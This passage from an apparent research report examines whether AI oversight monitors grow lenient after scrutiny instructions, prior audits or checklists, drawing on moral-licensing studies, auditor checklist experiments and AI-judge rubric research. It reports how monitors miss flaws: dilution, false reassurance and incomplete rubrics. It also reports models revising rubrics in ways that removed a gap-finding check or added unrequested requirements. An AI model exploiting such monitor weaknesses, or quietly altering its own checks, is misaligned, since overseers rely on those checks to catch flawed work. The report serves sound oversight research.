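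Castilla and Benard suggest, but did not test, that a meritocratic culture leads people to feel unbiased, which frees them to act on their biases. They cite Uhlmann and Cohen, who reported in 2007 that people primed to feel objective were more likely to recommend a man over a woman in a hiring exercise. As in Castilla and Benard's study, these participants had not done a good deed beforehand.

That experiment is probably the best human parallel to a prompt that calls a monitor "rigorous" or "objective". It suggests an explanation that doesn't involve moral credit, which is that people who feel objective may trust their first impressions more and check them less. A monitor that did the same would rely more on its first reading of an item, which could make it stricter or more lenient depending on that reading. The experiment's result also conflicts with Effron and Conway's proposal, since feeling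 objective is a matter of identity and should have led to consistency.

### How well the effect has held up

A first impression of the evidence for licensing would be favourable. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing*, combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an effect of d = 0.31. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, so at 0.31 the average person with a licence behaves worse than about 62% of people without one. (Despite the similar symbol, it has nothing to do with d', a monitor's discrimination.)

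The small size of these studies is a reason for doubt. They averaged about 81 participants, or about 40 in each of two groups. An experiment that small has less than a 30% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31, and it would need about 160 people per group to have a good chance. If most such studies report an effect, some that found none have probably gone unpublished. Consistent with this, Blanken and colleagues found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones.

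Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for publication bias with two methods. The first uses the tendency of small studies to report larger effects to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. It gave d = −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The second models how much more easily significant results get published, and gave d = 0.18, a little over half the original estimate. Kuper and Bott warn that the first figure may be too low and the second too high.

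Statistical corrections depend on assumptions about what is missing, so new experiments are better evidence. Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin reported in 2009 that people who wrote about themselves using words such as "caring" and "generous" then pledged less to charity and cooperated less. The effects were large (d of about 0.6), but each group had only 14 to 17 people. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014) reports that Blanken's group repeated the work with 105 and 150 Dutch students and 940 Americans recruited online, and found no licensing in any of the three attempts. Pooling the replications with the original studies gave an effect of 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.35.

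The replications also had a flaw, because about half of the participants either ignored the instruction to write about themselves or used the words to deny having the traits. Excluding those people didn't bring the effect back. Ferguson and colleagues note that Aquino and others used the same writing task in 2009 and found the opposite of licensing, a consistency effect in which people were more helpful afterwards.

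Monin and Miller's result has replicated somewhat better. The large Many Labs 3 project repeated their experiment at many sites and found an effect in the same direction, but Ferguson and colleagues report that its size was d = 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. The original figure appears to come from the men alone, whose published test statistic implies a d of about 0.88, so part of the drop may be due to a high original estimate. An experiment needs about 700 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.15 reliably.

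Their second study replicated less well. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated it online with 932 Americans, and reviewers approved the plan before data collection began. In the ethnicity scenario, the effect was close to zero (0.02 to 0.08, depending on whom they excluded). In the gender scenario, it was −0.38 to −0.50, a moderate effect opposite to the predicted direction. The credentials explanation also requires credentials to work better within one area than across areas, but they found no evidence of this.

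In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues replicated experiments drawn at random from the literature, because a replication of one famous experiment could fail for reasons peculiar to it. They identified about 110 eligible studies from 224 articles. Doctoral students each repeated one of the selected studies online, with two and a half times the original number of participants and an analysis plan fixed in advance. Some studies predicted different results in different conditions, so there were 25 findings to assess.

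Of the original findings, 73% had shown licensing and 4% consistency. Of the 25 replication results, only two (8%) showed licensing, one of them with marginal significance, while 20% showed consistency and 72% showed neither. The typical original study was far too small, with about an 11% chance of detecting the effect if it was as small as the replications found.

The audit's one serious limitation is that every replication took place online. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, give a reason to think this matters. They analysed 115 experiments, with 21,770 participants in total, and compared those in which someone could see the participant's behaviour with those in which no one could. After correcting for publication bias, they found a licensing effect of about 0.51 when participants were observed and −0.01 when they were not. They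 conclude that licensing is mainly about reputation, because someone whom others already think well of can relax a little without losing their good opinion.

This could plausibly reconcile the early laboratory results with the later online failures. But only 11 effects, from 546 people, came from clearly observed participants, and the corrected estimate of 0.51 has an interval from 0 to 0.79. The comparison is also between experiments that differ in many other ways. Monin and Miller's finding that credentials work even when the audience doesn't know about them doesn't fit the reputation theory well, though it is weak evidence by itself.

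Ferguson and colleagues criticised earlier reviews for including only studies whose authors had predicted licensing, and added studies that tested the same sequence of events under other names. Across 217 effects from 31,242 people, licensing appeared reliably when the experiment measured a bad act, such as cheating (g = 0.25, where g is a slightly corrected version of d), but not when it measured a good one, such as donating. Consistency appeared reliably only when people agreed to a small helpful request and then received a larger one (g = 0.44 towards consistency). None of the existing theories explains this pattern well.

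A monitor's miss fits both of Ferguson and colleagues' categories. If flagging a flaw is a good act, a miss is a failure to do good, and the studies of people give no reason to expect licensing. If certifying flawed work as sound is a bad act, a small effect is possible, though the studies still justify only modest suspicion. Most of the evidence is consistent with a real but small effect in some settings, probably those with an audience, but not with a general tendency to slacken after doing well.

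### Past conduct in language models

*Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, September 2026) tests whether past conduct affects the moral choices of language models. In its benchmark, MoralLedger, a model plays a character, learns one thing the character did last week, and then makes an unrelated decision. In one example, the model plays Alex, whose utility provider has mistakenly credited €30 to his account, and must choose whether to return all of the money, half or none.

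Only the history changes, and it may be good, bad or neutral (for example, "having an opinion"). La Cava and Tagarelli took 360 such acts from a collection of everyday behaviours that people had rated for morality, choosing only acts on which at least 80% of raters agreed. They paired these with 120 decisions they had constructed separately, and used 120 of the resulting 360 pairs for the final test.

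They did not count the models' answers. Instead, they read off the probability that the model gave to each of the three option labels, scaled so that the three added up to one. This detects shifts too small to change the answer. They repeated each question three times with the labels rotated, so that a preference for the letter A couldn't pass for a moral preference, and averaged the results. The effect of a good history is then:

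effect = average of [P(most moral option, good history) − P(most moral option, neutral history)]

If a model gives the honest option a probability of 0.60 after a good history and 0.55 after a neutral one, the effect is +5 percentage points. A positive effect means consistency, and a negative one would mean licensing. The table shows the results for all eight models, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Good history instead of neutral | Bad history instead of neutral |
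|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +9.7 (2.6 to 17.8) | −5.6 (−13.8 to 1.5) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.1 (0.9 to 7.6) | −1.0 (−4.0 to 1.7) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +3.8 (−2.0 to 10.1) | −0.5 (−7.0 to 5.6) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +3.3 (1.2 to 5.7) | −1.9 (−4.4 to 0.1) |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.2 (0.1 to 6.6) | −2.2 (−6.2 to 2.0) |
| Ministral 8B | +1.8 (0.6 to 3.0) | +0.9 (−0.1 to 2.0) |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.9 (−0.4 to 2.4) | −1.5 (−3.3 to 0.0) |
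| OLMo 2 1B | +0.3 (−0.1 to 0.6) | +0.1 (−0.2 to 0.5) |

A good history made the moral choice more likely in every model, and the interval excludes zero in five of them. The intervals also limit how large any undetected licensing effect could be. Qwen2.5 7B's extends to −2 points, and no other goes below −0.4. Bad histories had weaker effects. La Cava and Tagarelli describe Ministral's response to them as compensation, in which a bad deed leads to a better one, but the interval for that effect includes zero.

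The gap between good and bad histories ranged from 0.1 points in OLMo 2 1B to 15.4 in Gemma 2 9B. In five of the models, the moral choice also became steadily more likely as La Cava and Tagarelli replaced up to three neutral histories with good ones. If good deeds earned credits that excused later bad ones, adding more good deeds should have made the moral choice less likely.

Calling the models' behavior consistency may overstate it. When the history belonged to a different named person, the effect was clearly smaller in four models, but three still shifted compared with a neutral history. Histories that were pleasant but had no moral content also made three models choose the moral option more often. The effect therefore seems to depend partly on the general tone of the prompt and only partly on what this character did. A model that continues text in the same direction would produce much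 the same pattern, and so might one that has learned from stories that honest characters usually stay honest.

La Cava and Tagarelli also found a direction in the models' internal activations that separated good histories from neutral ones. Adding it while a model read a prompt with a neutral history raised the probability of the moral choice by up to 17.1 points, and subtracting it lowered the probability by up to 16.4. In seven of the eight models, adding the direction had a larger effect than describing a good deed in the prompt.

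The experiment is a fair test of credits, because the earlier deed was chosen independently of the decision, and credits are supposed to carry over between unrelated acts. It is a weaker test of credentials, because keeping €30 that belongs to someone else is not very ambiguous, and a good deed in another area wouldn't make it look innocent. The models were also small, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and they answered with a single letter and no reasoning. They were playing a character whose history was one line long, whereas a monitor that has finished an audit has produced the earlier text itself.

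### An instruction is not a deed

A scrutiny instruction differs from everything that licensing research calls a good deed, because a monitor told to "be rigorous" has only received a request and has not yet acted on it. In Monin and Miller's experiment, men who only read the statements gained no licence from them. Instructions may even weaken licensing, since people have less reason to take moral credit for following an order.

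However, people might not need to do a good deed to gain moral credentials. In *Moral Credentialing by Association*, Bradley-Geist, King and colleagues (2010) studied whether people can gain them through relationships with members of racial minorities, and emphasised close relationships that people had chosen themselves. If friendships can serve as a credential, a title such as "independent safety auditor" might too. But the developer, not the monitor, chooses the title, so even this broader version of the theory fits a prompt badly.

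The credits explanation also depends on self-image. People are said to misbehave after a good deed because they can tolerate thinking a little less well of themselves. A monitor doesn't need to have or protect a self-image to do its task, and none of the experiments on monitors has tried to measure one. People who behave badly also usually gain something, such as money, less work or the candidate they wanted, while a monitor gains nothing obvious by passing a flaw. Avoiding extra work is a possible motive, but Mazaheri and Mazaheri's test on Qwen3.6-27B produced evidence against it.

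Language models could still show the effect, because they learn from human writing and could reproduce a human pattern without having the motive behind it. The reputation theory may suit models better than the self-image theory, since every reply a model writes has a reader. If licensing were common in people, their writing would probably show some trace of it, and a model might pick it up. But the replications suggest that it isn't common, and in MoralLedger the models reproduced consistency instead.

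The term "moral licensing" can also be misleading. Most of the flags that the monitors in Mazaheri and Mazaheri's study dropped after a prior audit were wrong, and dropping a wrong flag is hard to describe as a moral lapse.

### Telling licensing from a higher threshold

Suppose an experiment did find that a monitor flags fewer items after a strict instruction or a finished audit. Its verdicts alone could not show whether licensing was the cause. Credentials are supposed to make doubtful things look more innocent, so imagine that they lower the apparent evidence against every item by an amount k, while the monitor's threshold stays at c. In the notation used earlier:

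z(H) = d'/2 − k − c

z(F) = −d'/2 − k − c

The usual formulas then leave d' unchanged and give a criterion of c + k. A monitor that finds less evidence in every case has the same miss and false-alarm rates as one that finds as much evidence as before but requires more of it.

Ethan Meyers, who reviewed Xiao and colleagues' replication, made a similar objection to Monin and Miller's experiment in the reviews that accompany *Revisiting moral licensing* (Chambers, 2023). He points out that a greater willingness to prefer a man doesn't show that people had reinterpreted the preference as innocent. Xiao and colleagues agreed to ask participants directly whether they considered the preferences prejudiced.

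Asking a monitor how likely an item is to be flawed would help less than it seems, because a monitor may simply have come to expect fewer flaws. Write p for the share of items that it expects to be flawed. Under the same theory, the threshold that minimises the expected harm is:

c = ln[ ((1 − p)/p) × (harm of a false alarm / harm of a miss) ] / d'

For a monitor with a d' of 2 that treats both errors as equally bad, lowering p from 50% to 40% raises the best threshold from 0 to 0.20, which is more than the 0.16 rise in Mazaheri and Mazaheri's table for Ministral after a prior audit. A modest change in expectations could therefore produce leniency of the size researchers have observed. It would also lower the monitor's stated probabilities, just as credentials would.

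Greater leniency toward borderline items isn't a sign of licensing either. Both explanations of licensing predict it, but so does any rise in the threshold for flagging an item, because a higher threshold changes the verdicts only on items that were close to it.

Licensing makes distinctive predictions about how the effect depends on the earlier deed, particularly on who did it and whether it was good. The table compares these predictions with those of a plain threshold shift, which might come from changed expectations or from the format of the earlier conversation.

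| Comparison | Plain threshold shift | Credits | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor's own audit, or the same audit by another model | Equally lenient | More lenient after its own | More lenient after its own |
| A good deed unrelated to auditing, or a neutral act | No difference | More lenient after the good deed | No difference |
| A finished audit, then an unrelated moral choice | No change in the choice | A worse choice | No change in the choice |

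The clearest evidence for moral credits would be a monitor that lets more flaws through after returning someone's lost money than after an equally long neutral exchange, because expectations about flaws could hardly explain the difference. Moral credentials are harder to isolate. They depend on comparing a monitor's own work with someone else's, and a model may respond to where a text appears in the conversation for reasons unrelated to morality.

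The limited evidence points away from licensing. In the prior-audit experiment, Ministral was less lenient when the audit appeared as its own than when it appeared in the user's message, the opposite of what credits and credentials predict. The choices in MoralLedger also moved opposite to what credits predict, though in other models and a different task.

Timing offers a simpler test of whether licensing explains the effect of a scrutiny instruction. Licensing requires the monitor to have already done something creditable, so leniency should appear only after the monitor has acted on the instruction. If a monitor with an empty context is already more lenient on the first item it reads, the cause must be how it interprets the instruction.

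## Checklists and false reassurance

A checklist could make a monitor more lenient for reasons unrelated to moral credit. Developers increasingly turn a scrutiny instruction into a list of questions, such as whether the agent deleted files or sent data outside the company, because a list seems harder to skimp on than a request to be thorough. But a monitor with a list may look only for the listed flaws and miss one it would otherwise have noticed. It may let many harmless answers outweigh one alarming answer, an effect psychologists call dilution. It may also treat the completed list as reassurance about matters no question covered.

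In an invented example of dilution, a monitor answers ten questions about an agent's session and rates each answer from 1 (harmless) to 10 (alarming). It flags the session if the ratings average 3 or more. Nine answers are harmless and get a 1. The tenth is that the agent copied a customer database to an outside server, and it gets a 10. The average is (9 × 1 + 10) / 10 = 1.9, so the session passes. If it had answered only the database question and three of the others, the average would have been (3 × 1 + 10) / 4 = 3.25, and the monitor would have flagged the session.

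The monitor's mistake is to count harmless answers as evidence of innocence. An agent that steals data is about as likely as any other to name its files neatly, so neat file names should not change the monitor's suspicion. For each answer, the monitor should multiply the odds of a flaw by how many times more likely that answer is in a flawed session than in a sound one. If the odds start at 1 to 99 and copying the database is 50 times more likely in a flawed session, the odds rise to 50 to 99, a probability of about 34%. The nine uninformative answers each multiply the odds by 1, so adding more of them does not lower the odds.

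### Fraud checklists in auditing

The most direct human evidence comes from financial auditors, who have long used lists of "red flags", or warning signs of fraud such as aggressive sales targets. *The Differences In Perceived Level Of Fraud-Detecting Effectiveness* (Moyes, 2007) describes an American standard that requires auditors to use 42 red flags, up from 25 in the previous standard. The standard groups them under incentive, opportunity and attitude, partly to keep such a long list from causing dilution.

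Wood's *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* summarises an early experiment by Pincus (1989), which compared auditors with and without a red-flag questionnaire on one case that involved fraud and one that did not. In the fraud case, auditors with the questionnaire rated the risk of fraud lower than those without it. In the other case, the questionnaire made no significant difference. A higher threshold for suspicion would probably have lowered the ratings in both cases, so it looks more like the questionnaire made auditors less able to tell the two cases apart.

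Pincus offered two possible explanations. Auditors with the questionnaire may have considered fewer relevant facts, or they may have given good and neutral signs as much attention as bad ones, while those without it concentrated on the bad ones. The results don't show which explanation is right.

Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, found a similar effect among 69 auditors who assessed a case taken from a real fraud prosecuted by the SEC. Auditors who used a standard risk checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without one. The study had no honest company for comparison, so the checklist could have made the auditors more lenient toward every company or only worse at recognising fraud.

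Wood tested whether dilution was the cause. She gave a description of a textbook publisher to 140 auditors, who had about three years' experience on average. Half of the versions described a company at high risk of fraud, with pay tied to aggressive sales goals and a board full of the chief executive's relatives. Some versions also included six irrelevant facts, such as that the company had dropped one of its 11 paid holidays. About half of the auditors filled in a list of 19 red flags as they read. The table gives the auditors' average ratings of the risk of fraud, from 0 to 9.

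| Company | Facts in the description | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Relevant only | 7.00 | 6.07 |
| High risk | Relevant and irrelevant | 6.50 | 6.60 |
| Low risk | Relevant only | 5.58 | 5.61 |
| Low risk | Relevant and irrelevant | 4.82 | 5.37 |

Irrelevant facts lowered the ratings by an average of 0.63 points among auditors with the list and raised them by 0.15 among those without it. Wood's explanation is that a list of red flags describes a typical fraudulent company, so auditors count anything that doesn't match it as a sign of honesty.

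The evidence for this is weak. The difference was significant (p = 0.040) only on a one-tailed test, which doesn't check for an effect in the opposite direction. The auditors without the list showed no dilution, although earlier studies had found it in similar auditors.

Wood's averages don't support her broad conclusion that the list impaired judgement. Averaged over both types of description, auditors rated the high-risk company 1.55 points above the low-risk one with the list, but only 0.85 points above it without the list. This difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that the list may have helped auditors distinguish high risk from low risk, even while making them more sensitive to irrelevant facts. For the high-risk company, irrelevant facts only cancelled out the extra suspicion the list had created.

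False reassurance better explains the result of *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* (van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2013). In that study, 55 Dutch auditors rated the acceptability of two aggressive accounting methods on an 11-point scale. About half first completed a checklist on whether the accounts disclosed certain facts, such as the details of a loss on a patent. A company can disclose everything it should and still use a dubious method, so the checklist answers had no bearing on whether the methods were acceptable.

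Auditors who completed the checklist were more accepting of both methods. Their average ratings were 6.22 and 5.78, compared with 4.21 for both methods among the other auditors. These differences are large, at roughly one standard deviation. The published version, *Disclosure Checklists and Auditors’ Judgments of Aggressive Accounting* (2017), attributes them to "a less critical state of mind". The auditors didn't seem to notice this, since those in every condition said they had looked critically at the accounts.

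The number of disclosures that an auditor marked as missing had no correlation with the ratings, though auditors who treated the ticks as evidence should have been less accepting when they found more missing. This suggests that completing the list mattered more than the answers, but only about 27 auditors used it, so the experiment could have missed a modest correlation.

The effect was larger among auditors hired by the company's management than among those working for an independent audit committee. A monitor doesn't have a client to please in the same way, so it may show a weaker effect. The accounting methods also broke no rules, and van Rinsum and colleagues designed the cases to be ambiguous. The experiment therefore shows that the auditors were lenient, but not that they missed anything they should have caught.

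Checklists have also helped auditors. Van Rinsum and colleagues cite Bonner, Libby and Nelson (1996), who found that a checklist improved auditors' estimates of probability, and Bierstaker and Thibodeau (2006), who found that auditors with a questionnaire identified more weaknesses in a company's internal controls. Boritz and Timoshenko (2014), in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*, argue that some of the criticism applies only to generic lists whose answers auditors combine by personal judgement. They expect better results from lists tailored to the client, with a formula to combine the answers. This is a reasonable reply to Pincus and to Asare and Wright, but a formula that averages the answers would have the same fault as the monitor in the invented example.

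### Lists of steps and lists of clues

The best-known evidence for checklists comes from medicine. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11.0% to 7.0% when eight hospitals around the world introduced a surgical safety checklist. They compared each hospital's results before and after the introduction, so other changes may have contributed. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues found much smaller changes at 101 hospitals in Ontario, from 0.71% to 0.65% for deaths and from 3.86% to 3.82% for complications. Neither change was statistically significant.

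*More than a tick box* (Burian, Clebone and Dismukes, 2018) describes the evidence for medical checklists as mixed and recommends more attention to how hospitals develop and use them. The disagreement is about how much the surgical checklist helps, and neither of the two large studies suggests that it made surgeons careless.

The surgical checklist consists mostly of steps, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. Each step is complete once the team has actually done it, and nobody needs to combine it with the others to reach a conclusion. Red flags for fraud are only clues, so an auditor who has ticked every box must still decide whether the company is committing fraud. Dilution can occur only in that decision. Both types of list can leave something out, but the omission matters more in a list of clues because people use the list to reach a conclusion about the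 whole case.

Monitors check whether an agent took a particular step, such as running the tests, and also make judgements, such as whether its patch is safe. Simple code can often do the first kind of check. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) shows why the distinction matters. The researchers planted faults in records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the faults, but it accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check.

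A rule-based program caught 71% of the faults and a majority vote of AI judges caught 87%, but together they caught 97%. The program also found skipped checks in 9 of 587 unaltered runs that the grader had accepted. In these runs the agent had correctly decided to order nothing, but without looking up the result that justified the decision, an error that a grader considering only the outcome would miss.

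### Flaws missing from an AI judge's list

For AI judges, the hypothesis depends on whether a checklist makes them miss flaws that aren't on it, which most studies of checklists don't measure. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models with checklists that GPT-4o had written in six ways, and measured how well the models' judgements agreed with people's. When the models chose the better of two responses, six of the eight agreed least with people when they had no checklist. When they scored single responses from 1 to 5, no way of writing the checklist was consistently best, and using checklists only where a model's scores were inconsistent brought no significant improvement.

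Neither agreement with people nor accuracy shows whether the checklists made the models more lenient. The comparison is also between two careful methods, because the models without a checklist had to explain their reasoning first, while the others went through the list instead.

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge would catch flaws its checklist didn't cover. They wrote security reports on 12 invented cloud systems and asked Claude models to judge them with yes-or-no checks, where a single "no" failed the report. Of the 72 flawed reports, 12 left out a real weakness that the writer of the checks hadn't anticipated. With six hand-written checks per system, the judge caught the other 60 flawed reports but none of these 12.

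The judge caught all 12 when given a different list that included an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system. The fault was therefore in the list's contents, and the judge could find an unexpected flaw when the list included an instruction to look for one.

But the hand-written list probably didn't cause the misses. Without a list, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every report that left out a weakness the researchers had planted, Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 83.3% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 75.0%. With the hand-written list, Sonnet caught them all. Asgari and colleagues didn't test judges without a list on the 12 unanticipated omissions, but since Sonnet missed every planted omission without one, the list can hardly have made it less attentive to other omissions.

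Longer lists made the judge stricter on material that people had labelled. The table shows the results for summaries of conversations (SummEdits) and for answers and summaries based on source documents (RAGTruth). H and F are Sonnet's detection and false-alarm rates, and d' and c are calculated from them as before.

| Texts | Checks | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEdits | None | 76.0% | 8.9% | 2.05 | +0.32 |
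| | 3 | 77.4% | 13.7% | 1.85 | +0.17 |
| | 10 | 83.6% | 23.3% | 1.71 | −0.12 |
| RAGTruth | None | 88.1% | 19.4% | 2.04 | −0.16 |
| | 3 | 92.5% | 22.5% | 2.19 | −0.34 |
| | 10 | 95.0% | 58.8% | 1.42 | −0.93 |

The criterion fell as the checklist grew, meaning the monitor became stricter rather than more lenient. Because a single "no" was enough to fail a text, every added check was another chance to reject it. Ten independent checks that each wrongly reject 5% of sound texts would together pass only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of them. Discrimination also seems to have fallen with ten checks, though the estimate of d' is imprecise with about 70 to 80 texts of each type.

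A more forgiving rule would have brought dilution back, with a single serious problem lost among satisfactory answers, as in the invented example. Asgari and colleagues found that letting a report pass with one "no" on an overly strict, model-written list raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%. But on the list that included the open question, 24 of the 72 flawed reports failed only one check. The forgiving rule would have passed all 24, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 67%.

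One result in this study is close to the report's hypothesis, although the instruction to look for gaps went to a model revising the list and not to the judge. Asgari and colleagues asked Claude models to review the lists for ambiguity, gaps and flaws that no check would catch. Opus deleted the open question for nearly every system, calling it "vague" in one of its notes. After four rounds, the judge's catch rate for unanticipated omissions fell from 100% to 25.0% in one run and 8.3% in another. Sonnet kept the question but turned it into a closed list of expected items, which also reduced the rate to 25.0%.

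The same request had the opposite effect on the hand-written list. Opus added requirements that the task did not include, mostly for advice on fixing the problems, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in the other. Asgari and colleagues conclude that a model moves a list toward its own standard for a good report, whether that makes the list stricter or more lenient. There were few unanticipated omissions, and all the judges and revisers were Claude models, but the changes were large and occurred with three different revisers.

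Medical benchmarks have the same gaps on a larger scale. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took an AI model's answers to questions from three medical benchmarks, inserted a single error into each, and scored both versions with the benchmark's own list of criteria. In one example, an answer that recommended a hundred times the safe dose received essentially the same score as the original. Identical scores were the most common result on all three benchmarks. Even on HealthBench, which distinguished the original answers from the altered ones best, the AUROC was only 0.599, where 0.5 is chance.

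Clinicians reviewed 117 of the pairs and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The scores were probably identical because no criterion covered the altered fact or because the judge failed to apply the one that did. Dilution doesn't explain identical scores, since marking down even one criterion for the error would have lowered the total at least slightly.

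Farrow and colleagues then took 380 pairs with identical scores and checked each claim in the answers against search results. This method isolated the inserted error in 88.7% of cases and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of errors that the lists had missed. It also found unsupported claims in 55.3% of the original answers, some of which may have been real errors. The inserted errors could therefore be found, but the search results gave the model new information. A fair test of the list would compare the same judge with and without it, which they didn't do on the three benchmarks.

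Putting an item on the list doesn't guarantee that the judge checks it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the meaning of a criterion while leaving the response unchanged, which should have reversed the verdict. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases in one set of responses and 32.2% in another, though some of these failures may be due to errors in the reversed criteria, which were written by a small model, Mistral-7B. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), one judge marked a requirement as met because a table row contained the market, the study period and the main conclusion, although it lacked the required fields. Other judges were too strict, failing work for not meeting demands that weren't on the list.

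A long list can also use up attention. *FactReview* (2026) describes an AI system that reviews scientific papers within a fixed budget of time and tokens. The system missed more known problems when it used the same questions for every paper than when the questions were chosen to suit each one. Adding questions about secondary claims raised the share of known problems found by 1.3 percentage points but lowered coverage by 1.5 points. Both effects are small, which suggests that a list of that length takes little attention away from other problems.

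The quality of the list seems to matter more. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a test in which carelessly generated criteria lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 55.6% to 42.9%. According to *RubricBench* (2026), AI judges do worse with criteria they write themselves than with criteria written by people, and more computation doesn't close the gap.

A good checklist can make a judge less lenient. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026), an automatically developed checklist reduced the number of failed agent runs that the judge passed. Adding four worked examples instead of a checklist increased that number, and accuracy was 61.3%, compared with 77.4% for the checklist. Labelled examples also made DeepSeek-V3 more lenient, so they may be riskier than a checklist.

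### The person who reads the verdict

A monitor's report can reassure people too much even if the monitor is careful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, as described by van Rinsum and colleagues, studied automation bias, a tendency to rely too heavily on automated aids. One form is failing to act on a problem because the aid gave no warning. A reviewer who looks only at flagged work would make this mistake whenever the monitor missed a flaw.

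A pass from the monitor justifies some reassurance, and how much is easy to calculate. Suppose 1% of items have a flaw on the monitor's list and another 1% have a flaw that isn't on it. The monitor catches 90% of the listed flaws. It flags 20% of sound items and the same share of items with unlisted flaws, because it can't recognise those flaws. Of 10,000 items, it passes 10 with a listed flaw, 80 with an unlisted flaw and 7,840 sound ones.

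Of the 7,930 items that pass, 10 have a covered flaw (0.13%, down from 1%) and 80 have an uncovered flaw (still 1%). A reviewer who assumes that the monitor catches 90% of all flaws, when it catches that share only of flaws on the list, would expect about 0.25% of passed items to be flawed. The true figure is 1.13%, more than four times as high.

People seem to draw conclusions from a missing warning. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues showed participants true and false news headlines and asked which they would consider sharing. When no headlines had labels, participants would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When some false headlines carried a warning, participants would consider sharing only 16.1% of those, but 36.2% of the false headlines without one. Participants apparently took the missing warning as a sign that someone had checked the headline and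 found it true. The effect disappeared when true headlines were labeled as true, presumably because unlabeled headlines then looked unchecked.

The warnings could still do more good than harm. If a share s of false headlines carries a warning, participants would share 16.1s + 36.2(1 − s) percent of all false headlines, which is below 29.8% whenever s is greater than about 0.32. By analogy, a monitor that flags at least a third of flawed items might improve the final result even if people check the unflagged items less carefully. This assumes that the reassurance doesn't grow as the monitor catches more flaws, which is doubtful because people would have more reason to trust it. Code reviewers are also obliged to check for flaws, unlike people deciding what to share online.

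Agreement between several monitors could make the problem worse. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the criteria made AI judges agree more with one another but not more with people. A reviewer may take a pass from three monitors as strong confirmation, but if all three follow the same incomplete list, they will all miss the same flaw.

In Asare and Wright's experiment, auditors who rated the risk of fraud higher were more inclined to consult fraud specialists, although they didn't plan better tests themselves. A checklist that lowers the rating may therefore also make auditors less likely to consult someone who could have found the fraud. AI monitors may be less easily reassured than people, since a detailed account of earlier checks made the monitors in Chen and colleagues' experiment more suspicious.

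## How to test an oversight prompt for the effect

None of the studies that varied strictness counted the flaws a monitor misses with and without a scrutiny instruction, but a team can count them for its own monitor. The test proposed here takes its parts from published studies, none of which combined them all.

Relying on another team's result is risky because different models respond to different parts of a prompt. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, had three models grade 153 undergraduate essays with 27 prompts, which varied in the detail of the criteria, the information about typical marks and the scoring method. The detail of the criteria explained 57% of the variation in Gemini 3 Flash's error across prompts. It had no significant effect on GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, for which the scoring method mattered most.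 These estimates are imprecise because each model was tested with only 27 prompts. The best prompt also differed between the three universities that supplied the essays.

### The prompts

The main test compares the monitor's current prompt with a copy in which neutral text of the same length replaces the scrutiny instruction. For example, "Be rigorous and sceptical, and look hard for flaws" could become "The record lists the agent's actions in time order". The neutral sentence shouldn't mention errors, care or consequences. It also shouldn't restate the task, because a plain restatement alone raised false alarms in Mazaheri and Mazaheri's screen. A third version, with the instruction deleted and nothing in its place, shows whether the neutral sentence itself has an effect.

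Everything else stays the same, including the item, the question and the output format. If the prompt demands quoted evidence, every version keeps that demand, because it changes what the monitor has to write. Mazaheri and Mazaheri enforced this kind of rule with automated tests that compared the finished prompts. Similar tests are worth using because a stray difference is easy to miss.

The team should write about five versions of the instruction, each with its own neutral counterpart. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found more than once that the wording they had chosen in advance gave an unrepresentative result. The answer options and their meanings must be the same in every version. *JudgeSense* withdrew its first benchmark partly because one prompt reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", which inflated disagreement for every judge.

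Some verdicts will change even when the prompt doesn't. *JudgeSense* separates this noise from the effect of wording by sending each item to the judge four times, twice with each of two wordings. The effect of rewording is the rate at which verdicts match when the same wording is repeated, minus the rate at which they match across the two wordings. When Llama 3.3 70B checked factual statements, for example, its verdicts matched 100% of the time with the same wording and 95.2% of the time across wordings, so rewording lowered agreement by 4.8 percentage points.

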